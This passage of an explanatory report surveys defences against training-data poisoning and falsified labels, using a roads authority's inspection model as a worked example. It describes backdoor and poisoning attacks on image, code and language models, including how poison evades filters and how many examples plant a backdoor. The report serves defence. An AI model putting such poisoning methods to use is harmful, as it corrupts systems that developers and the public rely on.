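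The signature on the cleaned files then rests on that person's word. A second engineer can check the files by running the same script on the signed originals and comparing the hashes, but only if both engineers use the same software and settings. The same problem arises with finished models. Developers sign the models they release, but people often run compressed versions made by others. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, looked at 198 popular collections of such compressed models. None recorded enough about how its makers had built the files for an outsider to rebuild and check them. When they worked out the missing settings for four of the collections, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight files exactly. The authority would need to write down the script's version and settings on the day, since working them out later is much harder.

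It also has to sign everything that affects the result. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through template files that publishers had left unsigned, and notes that signing the whole release would have stopped it. The equivalent files at the roads authority are the cleaning script and the instructions for labelling photographs.

### Provenance records

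A provenance record helps the authority find out which models are affected when something has gone wrong. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what the record should contain for each training run: the versions and hashes of the datasets, the code, the software and settings, the start and end times, and the hash of the resulting model. The person or system responsible signs the record, and the model's hash ties it to that model alone.

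Many existing tools would still not let the authority check what happened to a single record. According to *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026), they either describe where data came from without letting anyone verify the description, or keep tamper-proof logs that omit what happened to individual records. This is easy to fix for a small model. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so a list of hashes for all 20,000 records in a run takes 640 kilobytes, and the authority can keep one for every run.

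A signed provenance record is only a claim by whoever signed it. CoSAI treats these records as claims by a known party, so a buyer first decides whom to trust and can withdraw that trust if a claim turns out to be false. The signature is valuable in a dispute because a labelling firm that signs "two people checked every photograph" can't later deny having said so.

### How many people use these tools

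Few publishers of models keep or share such records. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them, and found that only 7.1 percent declared their training datasets in the site's data fields. A more ambitious format is the AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a model's ingredients, such as its datasets, licences and parent models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used a tool to generate one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models from information their publishers had posted. Every list had the required structure, but details such as the model's limitations and safety risks were often thin or missing.

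Signing is rare where it is voluntary. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) counted about 1,240 signatures among 2.02 million changes to models on Hugging Face in 2023, and only 296 of them were valid. Maven Central, a store of Java software, has required signatures since 2005, and 97.1 percent of its files were signed. More than a quarter of those signatures failed the check, nearly always because of a problem with the key, so requiring signatures doesn't ensure that people manage their keys properly.

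Counts of signatures can overstate how many people sign their own changes to software. *Claimed or Attested?* (Mockus, 2026) found signatures on 17.59 percent of 5.87 billion public changes, but only 0.74 percent of authors had signed with a key of their own. When somebody edits a file on the code-sharing site GitHub through a browser, GitHub signs the change with its own key, and two such shared keys accounted for 95.9 percent of the links between authors and keys. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025), a smaller study, found correct signatures from 82 of 1,723 contributors to machine-learning projects.

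A platform's signature shows that the change came through somebody's account. A thief who logs in to that account gets the same signature, so it doesn't protect against the second of the two attackers. Signing with a personal key does, unless the thief has stolen the key too.

Automatic signing by publishers has grown. OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software, backs a common format for signing models, and *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of a free tool for it. NVIDIA signs each version of a model before publishing it in its catalogue, a practice that CoSAI dates to March 2025. OpenSSF also describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, that signs models during upload without extra work for the author.

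The roads authority should probably copy this and have the portal sign the data, because voluntary signing has gone badly elsewhere. It should also have the training job check the signatures. Kliukovkin notes that people who download models still have to set up the check themselves. All these counts cover code and models, and there seems to be no comparable figure for signed datasets.

### After the authority finds tampering

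Suppose an intruder changes 120 joint labels in March and the authority retrains in April. If the training job checks the hashes, it stops before a model is trained on the false labels. The NSA advises auditing the whole database at that point, because there may be other changes. Banerjee and Aarne suggest hashing the stored files again periodically. Doing this every night would have revealed the change in March, when the logs were fresh and the intruder was perhaps still connected.

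The data is then simple to repair, because the log or the signed list shows which files changed and versioned storage still has the originals. A nightly backup can fail to help because it copies the false labels too, so the authority has to keep old versions for longer than it might take to notice an attack.

The damage is harder to undo if nobody checks and the fraud is discovered in November. Deleting the false labels from the database doesn't remove their effect from the model, because training has spread it across the weights. The authority should go back to last year's model, restore the data and retrain from scratch. Retraining takes seconds for logistic regression on 20,000 records. For a large language model it may cost millions, so the developer will be tempted to continue training on clean data instead, but this may leave the poison in place if the clean data doesn't contradict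 it. Any model built on the poisoned one needs the same treatment, and provenance records help to identify those models.

If a firm's account was stolen, the authority has to set aside everything submitted from it since the last login that the clerk recognises, and ask the firm to submit those repairs again from its own paperwork. The thief's records have no earlier, true version to restore, and returning the whole database to its state before the theft would discard months of honest records from the other 49 firms. If the date of the theft is uncertain, the authority should assume an earlier one. Losing some good records does little harm for potholes, but if the firm supplies 80 percent of the joint records, setting its records aside may leave almost nothing to train on.

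Restoring the data and the model doesn't undo the decisions the model made. Between April and November the authority inspected no bridge joints, and about 30 percent of them were defective. Inspectors have to go back to every joint repaired in those months, and their findings will also supply the missing labels.

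## How can false data be found when it comes from an authorised source?

When a paving firm overstates the thickness of its asphalt, its login, hash and signature are all still valid. The authority can detect the false record by comparing it with evidence that the firm doesn't control. It can also look for records that seem unusual compared with other firms' records, which is cheaper but can only raise suspicion.

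### Comparing records with independent evidence

Comparing the firm's reports with its asphalt supplier's delivery notes can reveal false thickness figures even if no single record looks wrong. Suppose the firm reports an average thickness of 6 centimetres on 400 repairs of 10 square metres each. That comes to 240 cubic metres, or about 576 tonnes at 2.4 tonnes per cubic metre. If the crews really laid 4 centimetres, the firm needed only 384 tonnes, and the delivery notes will show a third less asphalt than the firm's reports imply.

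The authority should get the notes from the supplier, because the firm can alter its own copies. The totals also don't show which repairs are thin, and a firm could hide the shortfall by buying the full amount and using what is left over on a private job.

Photographs are weaker evidence because the firm takes them. To prevent the firm from reusing old photographs, the portal could issue a random code for each repair and require the crew to write it on a board in the picture. But a crew can edit a picture, and a finished surface doesn't show how deep the asphalt goes. An inspector can measure the depth on site by cutting a core, a narrow cylinder of the road. The authority can't afford to do this for 20,000 repairs, so it has to choose which ones to inspect.

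### Re-inspecting at random

In the bridge-joint example, a bribed inspector recorded 120 defective joints as sound. Of the 500 joints in the data, 470 are recorded as sound, and 26 percent of those findings are false. If a second inspector revisits ten of the 470 at random, the chance of detecting at least one false finding is 95 percent. If the ten were drawn from all 20,000 records instead, the chance would be only 6 percent, and raising it to 95 percent would take about 500 visits.

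The authority should therefore draw a separate sample for each type of repair. Ten visits for each of the 15 types makes 150 visits. A careful firm would falsify only the 51 labels needed to end joint inspections, and finding one of them with the same certainty takes about 22 visits instead of ten.

One contradiction doesn't prove fraud, because the first inspector may have made a mistake or the joint may have failed after the inspection. Thirty visits would give a clearer answer, with about eight contradictions expected if the inspector took the bribe, and one or two if he is honest and errs 5 percent of the time.

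The authority should choose which joints to re-inspect after the first inspector has entered his findings. Otherwise, he could report honestly only on the joints that a colleague will check. The second inspector shouldn't see the first inspector's findings. Assigning inspectors to sites at random also helps, because the firm then doesn't know whom to bribe.

The authority should choose some joints to inspect without using the model's score. Otherwise, nobody will visit the joints that the model rates as safe, and no inspection can show that a rating is wrong. If the authority inspected 25 of the next 500 joints at random, it would expect to find seven or eight defects, while the corrupted model would predict one or two.

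### Limiting each source's share

The firm that specialises in joints could do so much harm because it supplied 400 of the 500 joint records. If the authority let no firm supply more than 20 percent of the records for any type of repair, the firm could contribute only 25 joint records alongside the other firms' 100. Even if all 25 were marked "sound", the recorded defect rate would be 30 out of 125, or 24 percent. That is above the authority's 20 percent threshold, so the inspections would continue. Any cap up to a third of the joint records would have the same result.

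If the firm is honest, the cap makes the estimated defect rate less precise, because using only a quarter of the records doubles the margin of error. The authority can recover a little of this precision by keeping all 400 records and giving each one a sixteenth of the normal weight in training, which limits the firm's influence to the same degree. Some training methods also tolerate a certain amount of bad data without a rule for each source.

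How well a cap works depends on how well the authority knows who is behind each account. One owner can register three paving companies, just as some of the workers whom Scale AI caught spamming its Bulba Experts programme came back. The limit should apply to each owner and, for the same reason, to each inspector.

### Checking labellers by comparing them

If the authority pays an outside company to label its photographs, it can ask for several labels per photograph and take the majority. Suppose three labellers choose between "sound" and "defective", and each errs 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them err or all three do:

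3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8 percent.

Two labellers who agree beforehand on a false answer always decide the outcome. Adding honest labellers reduces their influence, but each one added requires another label per photograph.

| Labellers per photograph | Wrong majority if all err independently | Wrong majority if two collude on a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 27% |
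| 7 | 0.3% | 8% |

Keeping the colluders apart is cheaper. If the company has 50 labellers and assigns three to each photograph at random, any two given labellers share about one photograph in 400. But if ten of the 50 collude, almost one photograph in ten goes to at least two of them. The company also has to know that its 50 accounts belong to 50 different people.

The 2.8 percent depends on the labellers' errors being unrelated. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) gives a strict version of this condition, requiring errors to come from pure mistakes or inattention and not from systematic biases related to the content. Labellers who follow the same altered manual or ask the same chatbot break this condition, and their majority can be wrong far more often than the formula predicts.

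Comparing labellers' answers can also expose individuals who supply bad labels. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on the discussion site Reddit, had eight paid workers label each post. In the first two batches of 1,000 posts, agreement between workers was 0.746 and 0.710, well below the expected 0.7975. The researchers then checked the labels and found that several prolific workers were answering without reading. All of them had met the marketplace's usual entry requirement of at least 1,000 completed tasks and a 98 percent approval rate. The researchers explain that clients often approve bad work because they fear bad reviews from workers.

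The researchers then calculated how often each worker agreed with the majority of the other seven. They removed the labels of anyone who scored below 25 percent and had other workers label those posts again.

That cutoff catches only extreme cases. Most of the posts supported neither side on Brexit, so a worker who clicked "neither" every time would have agreed with the majority on most of them. A bribed inspector who calls every repair "sound" would pass a similar test, because most repairs are sound.

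### Questions with known answers

A buyer can also mix in items whose answers it already knows. The authority could use photographs of repairs that its own engineers have cored. Suppose 20 of a worker's 400 photographs have known answers, and the worker falsifies 8 labels at random. The chance that at least one lie falls on a known item is

1 − C(380, 8) / C(400, 8) ≈ 0.34,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. So the check misses the worker two times out of three. To catch this worker 90 percent of the time, the authority would need about 100 known items, a quarter of the batch. Patience is cheaper: if the worker does the same in five batches, 20 known items in each will hit at least one lie 87 percent of the time.

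A wrong answer on a known item is useful evidence of lying only if honest workers rarely get those items wrong. A worker who errs 10 percent of the time gets two of the 20 known items wrong on average, and the liar's eight falsified labels add only 0.4 to that. The known items therefore have to be easy. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes the same for people who rate chatbot answers, using pairs in which one answer is almost certainly better.

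Using 20 known items in 400 labels follows a rule of thumb cited in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), that the number of known items should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. But that rule is for estimating a worker's general quality, which takes far fewer known items than catching eight deliberately false labels.

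Workers can also identify the test items. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) points out that they can compare their task lists and then answer honestly only on the items that appear in all of them. If two workers each get 380 ordinary photographs drawn at random from 20,000, they will share about seven of those. If the authority also gives everyone the same 20 known photographs, they will share all 20, and comparing a third worker's list would rule out nearly all the ordinary ones. The authority can counter this by keeping a large stock of known items and retiring each after one or two uses, but this is expensive because somebody trustworthy has to establish every answer.

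### Weighting labellers by their reliability

Majority voting counts a careless labeller as much as a careful one. To give the careful one more weight, the authority would have to know who is careful, and this seems to require the true answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way around this for patient records, where the true answer is often unavailable. Their method alternates between two estimates, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out in modern notation. Applied to road repairs, it works like this:

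1. Take a first guess at the truth for every repair, for instance the majority vote.
2. Using that guess, calculate the overall share of defective repairs. For each labeller, calculate how often they called a defective repair sound and a sound repair defective.
3. Using those rates, recalculate the probability that each repair is defective.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

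The probability in step 3 is

P = π·a₁·a₂·a₃ / (π·a₁·a₂·a₃ + (1 − π)·b₁·b₂·b₃),

where π is the share of defective repairs. The term a₁ is the probability that labeller 1 would have given the label they did if the repair were defective, and b₁ is the same probability if it were sound.

Suppose 30 percent of repairs are defective, Anna is right 95 percent of the time, and Ben and Carl are each right 60 percent of the time. Anna labels a repair "defective" and the other two label it "sound". The top of the fraction is 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0456, and the other term in the bottom is 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0126. The probability of a defect is therefore 0.0456 / (0.0456 + 0.0126), or 78 percent, whereas a majority vote would have labelled the repair "sound".

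*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve labellers, two of whom were wrong more often than chance, with three labels per item. When the labellers erred at different rates on the two classes, majority voting recovered 79.4 percent of the true labels and Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.1 percent. A simpler scheme that gave each labeller a single weight did no better than majority voting. Without the two bad labellers, and with errors that did not depend on the class, Dawid and Skene's method beat majority voting by only about three percentage points. In another simulation, in *STABLEVAL* (2026), majority voting degraded sharply with up to 40 percent adversarial labellers, while Dawid and Skene's method kept the lowest error.

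A labeller who is usually wrong is easy to detect, but a clever liar would be right nearly always. Suppose a labeller answers 392 of 400 photographs correctly and calls eight defective repairs "sound". A scheme with a single accuracy figure per labeller would rate this one 98 percent accurate. Suppose also that 30 percent of the repairs are defective, and that two honest colleagues with 90 percent accuracy both call one of the eight "defective". The scheme then scores "defective" at 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.0049 and "sound" at 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.0069, so it accepts the false label. Dawid and Skene's method makes this harder for the liar by estimating separate error rates for defective and sound repairs, because the eight lies are 2 percent of all the labeller's answers but almost 7 percent of the answers on defective repairs.

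*Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) tested attacks on schemes that weight workers' numerical estimates by reliability, and found that the results could be badly distorted if 10 percent of workers were malicious. One proposed defence takes the median of several weighted averages. The other estimates each worker's influence on the result and removes workers who look malicious.

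Dawid and Skene's method also fails when colluders outnumber honest labellers on the same items. Its first guess is then the colluders' answer, so it rates the honest labellers as unreliable. The method is no help if only one person labels each item, as is usual with the authority's inspectors. The random re-inspections would give some items a second label, and the cored repairs would supply some of the true answers in advance.

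### Searching for unusual records

The simplest statistical check flags values far from the average. If thickness averages 5 centimetres with a standard deviation of 1 and follows a normal distribution, flagging anything more than three standard deviations away will pick out about 54 of 20,000 honest records. The rule is useful because records that far out affect a fitted line much more than typical ones do. But it misses a firm that lays 3 centimetres and reports 5, because the reported value is exactly average.

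Comparing whole firms can reveal more. If about half of other firms' repairs are thick and one firm reports that all 400 of its repairs were, someone should ask why. There may be an innocent reason, such as a contract for main roads only.

For images, text and other data without neat columns, the screening uses the model's own internal numbers. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation, before it gives an answer. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, observed that training on a backdoor makes the trigger stand out in these representations, because the trigger predicts the label so well. Their method trains a model on the suspect data and then takes all the examples with one label. It finds the direction v in which their representations vary most, and gives each example the score

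τ = ((R − m)·v)²,

where R is the example's representation and m is the average for that label. It removes the examples with the highest scores, does the same for every other label, and trains a new model on what is left.

Tran and colleagues proved that such a method can separate the two groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and σ² is a limit on how much each group varies. This guarantee requires the averages to be about 11σ apart at 5 percent poison and about 35σ apart at 0.5 percent. Smaller distances may still be enough, but the result helps explain why small amounts of poison are hard to find this way.

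The method was tested on a standard set of 50,000 small photographs with ten labels, to which 250 mislabelled images with a trigger had been added. It often removed all 250, and in the worst case it missed 57. The defender has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the method removes one and a half times that many from each label. With a correct guess of 250, it removes 3,750 images, of which at least 3,500 are clean.

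This defence fails against less obvious poison. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images had correct labels and no visible trigger. The researchers gave the defence the category that contained the 100 poisoned images and let it flag 135 images out of 800. In most tests it found none of the poisoned ones.

The settings also make a large difference. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested the method on models that work with program code and found that the usual settings were not the best in two thirds of their scenarios. In one scenario, an attack that poisoned 5 percent of the data still succeeded every time after cleaning with the usual settings, but only 4.29 percent of the time with better ones. No settings worked best everywhere. They could identify the best settings because they had planted the backdoor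 themselves and could measure whether it still worked. A real defender can't do that, although Le and colleagues propose a less computationally demanding measure to guide the choice.

They also found that the share of poison removed, which earlier studies used to choose settings, was only weakly related to whether the attack still worked. This fits the finding that a backdoor needs a certain number of poisoned examples, since a filter that removes most of them may still leave enough.

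### Comparing with verified examples

A defender can check a few examples by hand and use them as a reference for judging the rest. Most earlier methods of this kind need 100 to 10,000 examples that are certainly clean, and they are fragile. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) report in *SAGE* that a single poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones pushed one such method's performance below random guessing. Checking by eye is also unreliable. They cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86 percent of poisoned images whose labels were correct.

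SAGE, which Han and colleagues published in October 2026, uses far fewer examples, but some of them have to be confirmed poison. For ten categories of image, the researchers used 22: two clean images from each category and two poisoned ones. They trained a separate network on other pictures so that similar images get similar representations. Each unverified image then gets the score

g = Σ exp(t·sⱼ)·gⱼ / Σ exp(t·sⱼ),

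where sⱼ is its similarity to verified example j, and gⱼ is 1 if that example is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The constant t determines how much the closest examples dominate. The method removes any image that scores 0.5 or more.

When t is 13, roughly its value in one of their tests, an image with a similarity of 0.8 to each of the two poisoned examples and 0.6 to each of the 20 clean ones scores 0.57 and is removed. If its similarity to the clean ones were 0.65, it would score 0.41 and be kept.

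In every test of three attacks aimed at a single target picture, SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images, and the attacks then succeeded at most 5 percent of the time. Between 35 and 51 percent of the images it removed were clean, but that was at most about 500 of the 49,500 clean images. A competing method discarded about 20,000 images to achieve the same protection against one attack. On a harder dataset with 200 categories, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, and the attack's success rate fell from 30 to 10 percent. SAGE was also weaker against four backdoors, which still worked on 13 to 46 percent of images with the trigger, down from about 90 percent.

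SAGE removed several times as many clean images when the researchers picked the clean examples at random instead of picking two per category. They did not test what happens if a verified example is wrong, or if an attacker deliberately makes the poisoned images different from each other.

The method also can't start until somebody has confirmed a case of poisoning, which is an obstacle for a developer who suspects nothing. The roads authority is better off because random re-inspection produces both kinds of verified record the method needs, although nobody seems to have tested it on such records.

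A developer could instead make poisoned examples and train a detector on them. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, did this with 500 normal and 500 altered images, and their detectors correctly classified between 97 and 100 percent of the held-out test images. The same technique produced the altered images for both training and testing, so these figures are a poor guide to how well the detectors would catch an attack that the defender didn't think of.

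### Tracing a bad output to its source

Sometimes the first sign of poisoned training data is a model that behaves strangely, and an investigator can work backwards from that behaviour to the examples responsible. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a tool that does this for code-completion models. When a user reports a dangerous completion, a language model describes what makes it dangerous. CodeTracer picks the 500 training files most similar to the reported code, and the language model judges whether each one does the same dangerous thing.

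In most tests, Gao and colleagues hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. The tracing method CodeTracer missed at most 3 percent of the poisoned files across eight attacks, while ten other methods missed between 17 and 100 percent. After the files it found were removed, the attacks succeeded at most 3 percent of the time. In one test, 40 of the 60 files it flagged were clean, which is tolerable because a programmer can read 60 files in a day.

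The tool depends on honest reports. Gao and colleagues warn that an attacker could invent a bad completion to get clean data removed, and suggest having a person check the reports. A paving firm could likewise make a false complaint about a score to discredit a rival's records.

Other methods compare how training on an example and training on an unwanted answer would each shift the model's weights. The list of these shifts is called the gradient. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) made this comparison fast enough for large fine-tuning sets. They tested it on two models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code. Given a random insecure example and a random secure one, the method ranked the insecure one closer to the harmful answers 86.5 percent of the time for one model but only 60.4 percent for the other, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

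Results on backdoors conflict. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) found that several common tracing scores did about as well as chance on a backdoor in a language model. Changing which feature of the answer the method traced raised the best of them to 73 percent on the same scale. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) also found that gradient methods did poorly in a test on 5,000 examples, 5 percent of them poisoned. In the same test, a method that used the model's internal representations identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100 percent precision. A defender who doesn't know the type of backdoor has no good way to choose between these methods in advance.

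| Method and test | Poison found | Clean examples flagged | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, mislabelled images (Tran and colleagues) | 193 to 250 of 250 | At least 3,500 of 50,000 | One extra training run and a guess at the amount of poison |
| Spectral signatures, correctly labelled images (*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*) | None of 100 in most tests | 135 of 700 in those tests | The same, with the poisoned category known |
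| SAGE, attacks on a single picture (Han and colleagues) | 480 to 500 of 500 | About 270 to 510 of 49,500 | 22 verified images, 30 minutes of training once, 4 minutes per 50,000 images |
| CodeTracer, program code (Gao and colleagues) | At least 97% | 40 of 80,000 in one test | A reported bad output, then 47 seconds and $0.33 |
| Gradient comparison, insecure code (Reddy and colleagues) | Ranks examples only | Depends on the cutoff | Known unwanted answers, and about an hour on eight high-end processors for 939,343 examples |

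Most of these results come from tests in which the researchers already knew the attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, poison survived 11 defences that work by checking or cleaning the data, although some of the same defences caught older, cruder attacks completely. Filtering alone is therefore not enough, and a developer also has to control who supplies the data and test the finished model.

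## Can a model be trained safely when some of its data may be false?

Some false records will get past any screening. The roads authority can still train its model so that no single contractor decides the outcome, and then test the finished model for damage.

### Twenty-five models and a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposed splitting the training data into fixed groups, training a separate model on each, and letting the models vote on every new case. A false record can then corrupt only the model that learned from it.

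The authority could put its 50 contractors into 25 groups of two and train one model on each group's 800 records. Suppose 18 models vote to inspect a certain repair and 7 vote against. At worst, a dishonest contractor can switch its model's vote from "yes" to "no". Five switched votes would still leave a majority of 13 to 12 for inspection, but a sixth would reverse the result. So no five contractors can change this prediction, whatever they submit.

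In general, the number of corrupted groups that a vote can withstand is

r = ⌊(a − b)/2⌋,

where a is the number of votes for the winner, b is the number for the runner-up, and the brackets mean rounding down. (If a tie would go to the runner-up, the gap counts as one smaller.) A unanimous vote of 25 withstands 12 corrupted groups, and a vote of 13 to 12 withstands none.

The authority doesn't need clean data for this, or any idea of who is lying. If five of the groups already contain lies, replacing the lies with true records would change at most five votes, and the decision would be the same.

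In the bridge-joint fraud, a single model trained on all the records would have stopped the inspections, but with one model per group, the authority could expect a vote of roughly 18 to 7 in favor of inspecting. All 400 of the specialist's joint records, including the 120 false findings, fall into one group, whose model votes against inspecting joints. The other 24 groups share the remaining 100 joint records, about four each. If nothing else in the records matters, a model votes to inspect when at least one of its four joints was defective, because one in four is above the 20 percent threshold. With a true defect rate of 30 percent, the chance of that is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent, so about 18 of the 24 models vote to inspect.

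### What the guarantee depends on

The authority has to know who controls each account, because an owner with firms in six different groups, or a thief with six stolen passwords, could reverse the vote alone.

The grouping also has to suit the kind of attacker expected. Levine and Feizi assign each record to a group by a hash of its content, so their guarantee holds for a limited number of false records, not a limited number of dishonest suppliers. Their method would spread one contractor's 400 records over all 25 groups, about 16 in each, so the contractor could corrupt every model. Grouping by contractor avoids this, as long as a contractor's group never depends on what other contractors submit.

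No other step may let one group's records affect another group's model. If the authority scaled every thickness by the average over all 20,000 records, one firm's absurd figures would affect all 25 models. Levine and Feizi found a small error of this kind in a network design they had borrowed. The design took its scaling constants from the whole training set, so they recalculated the constants for each group.

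Inspectors are a bigger problem for the authority, because one inspector may visit repairs by all 50 firms and could then corrupt every group with false findings. Assigning each inspector to a single group would restore the guarantee, but each would then deal with the same two firms all year, which makes bribery easier. It is probably better to keep assigning inspectors at random and rely on second inspections to catch dishonest ones.

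Even when all these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only a prediction's stability, and a stable prediction can still be wrong. If every contractor used the same badly calibrated gauge, all 25 models would learn the same error and might vote for it unanimously. The guarantee also applies to each prediction separately, so five contractors who can't change the decision on one repair may be able to change it on another where the vote was closer.

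According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), voting also protects inputs that contain a backdoor trigger, as long as the trigger would have no effect on a model trained on clean data.

### The cost in accuracy

Each model learns from only a twenty-fifth of the data, so it is less accurate than one model trained on everything. The vote makes up for some of this, but how much depends on the task. Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits, traffic signs and small photographs of ten kinds of object:

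| Training data | Groups | Examples per group | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Added or removed examples that half of the predictions withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | about 780 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | about 390 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
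| 50,000 photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 photographs | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

Networks that learn from all 50,000 photographs commonly exceed 90 percent accuracy, so the protection lowers accuracy by at least 20 points. Splitting the data into more groups can also weaken the guarantee, as the results for the photographs and traffic signs show, because models trained on too few examples make different predictions and the votes become close.

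For the roads authority, 800 records per model is probably enough for potholes but not for rare repairs. Suppose every contractor is honest and 17 percent of bridge joints are defective, which is below the threshold for inspection. A single model with 500 joint records would usually correctly decide against inspection. A model with only four joint records would vote to inspect 53 percent of the time, so the 25 models together could reach either decision. The specialist's 400 honest records would hardly help, since they count for only one of the 25 votes.

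Much less accuracy is lost if only the labels can be false. Each model can then learn what the data looks like from all the examples without their labels, and use labels only from its own group. Levine and Feizi kept 89.0 percent accuracy on the photographs this way with 1,000 groups, and half of the predictions withstood 392 false labels. This method would suit photographs of repairs that the authority's own staff take and an outside company labels, but not the repair records, because the contractors write those themselves.

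*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later refined the method by using each example to train several models, in a fixed pattern that strengthens the guarantee. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes n examples to learn, a training set of N examples can withstand only about N/n false ones. If that is right, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible protection, though that factor could still make a large practical difference.

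### Voting with language models

Researchers have applied the method to language models, but only to small ones and only during fine-tuning. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) split 50,000 examples of choosing the right software tool for a request into 500 groups of 100. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a model with about one billion weights on each group. The copies' combined vote chose the right tool 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the model before fine-tuning. These figures don't show how much splitting the data reduced accuracy.

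For the median test request, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to make the vote choose another tool. That is well above the 50 to 90 examples that were enough to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But a labelling firm could easily write 500 of the examples, and if the developer sorted the data into groups at random, the firm's examples would reach about 316 of the 500 groups, so here too the developer would have to group the data by supplier.

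Running 500 models for every request took 150 seconds per answer on one processor, instead of 0.3. Ghitu and Wicker point out that running the models in parallel would remove the delay, but this takes far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of the network made the vote about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54 percent and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

Longer answers are harder to protect because each word depends on the words before it, so one changed word can alter everything that follows. Ghitu and Wicker also trained models with one to four billion weights on human ratings split into 20 groups. On average, the basic vote guaranteed only about the first six tokens of an answer against one altered rating, and less than one token against nine. It did better at ruling out one particular harmful answer, guaranteeing eight or nine tokens against nine altered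 ratings.

In practice the vote protected against more poisoning than it was guaranteed to. When Ghitu and Wicker manipulated 10 percent of the ratings to make models bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla, the most successful attack worked 48.9 percent of the time on a single model and 5.7 percent of the time on the vote. If the poison was spread evenly, it reached all 20 groups, far more than the guarantee covers. The vote may have helped because each model was trained on only a twentieth of the poisoned examples, too few to learn the behaviour.

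These guarantees cover only the fine-tuning data. All the copies start from the same pre-trained model, so if poisoned web text had planted a backdoor in that model, every copy would have it. Nobody seems to have trained a large language model from scratch this way. Doing so with 20 groups would mean training 20 models, each on a twentieth of the text.

### Trimming and down-weighting

Methods that need less computation train a single model and limit the effect of suspicious data during training. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) places these methods between screening the data before training and examining the model afterwards.

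One approach is to replace the ordinary average with one that ignores extremes. At each training step, the authority could calculate an average correction from each contractor's records, drop the three highest and three lowest, and average the other 44. Suppose the records of 47 honest firms would each move a weight by about −0.2, and those of three firms with absurd thickness figures would each move it by +5. The ordinary average is +0.11, which moves the weight in the wrong direction, while the trimmed average is still about −0.2.

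The trimmed average would also discard data from honest firms that do unusual work. The bridge-joint specialist's data on joints is an outlier whether or not the firm is lying.

Other methods drop examples that the model fits poorly, or give them less weight. This works when false records are a small minority among similar records, but it would backfire with the joints. After the fraud, 6 percent of the joints are recorded as defective, so a joint that an inspector truthfully recorded as defective has a loss of −ln(0.06), or 2.81, while one falsely recorded as sound has a loss of 0.06. The method would therefore drop the 30 true findings of defects before any of the 120 false records.

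Such methods also have weaker theoretical guarantees than voting. Levine and Feizi cite a 2019 algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues that provably produces a model close to the one clean data would have produced. But the proof relies on assumptions about the distribution of the clean data and does not guarantee any particular prediction. Other proofs cover only average accuracy, which the joint fraud barely changes.

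### Testing the finished model by source

An overall accuracy score would also miss the firm that lays thin asphalt and reports it as thick. To find that firm, the authority can test the model separately on each firm's repairs, using repairs left out of the training data and findings from an inspector independent of the firm.

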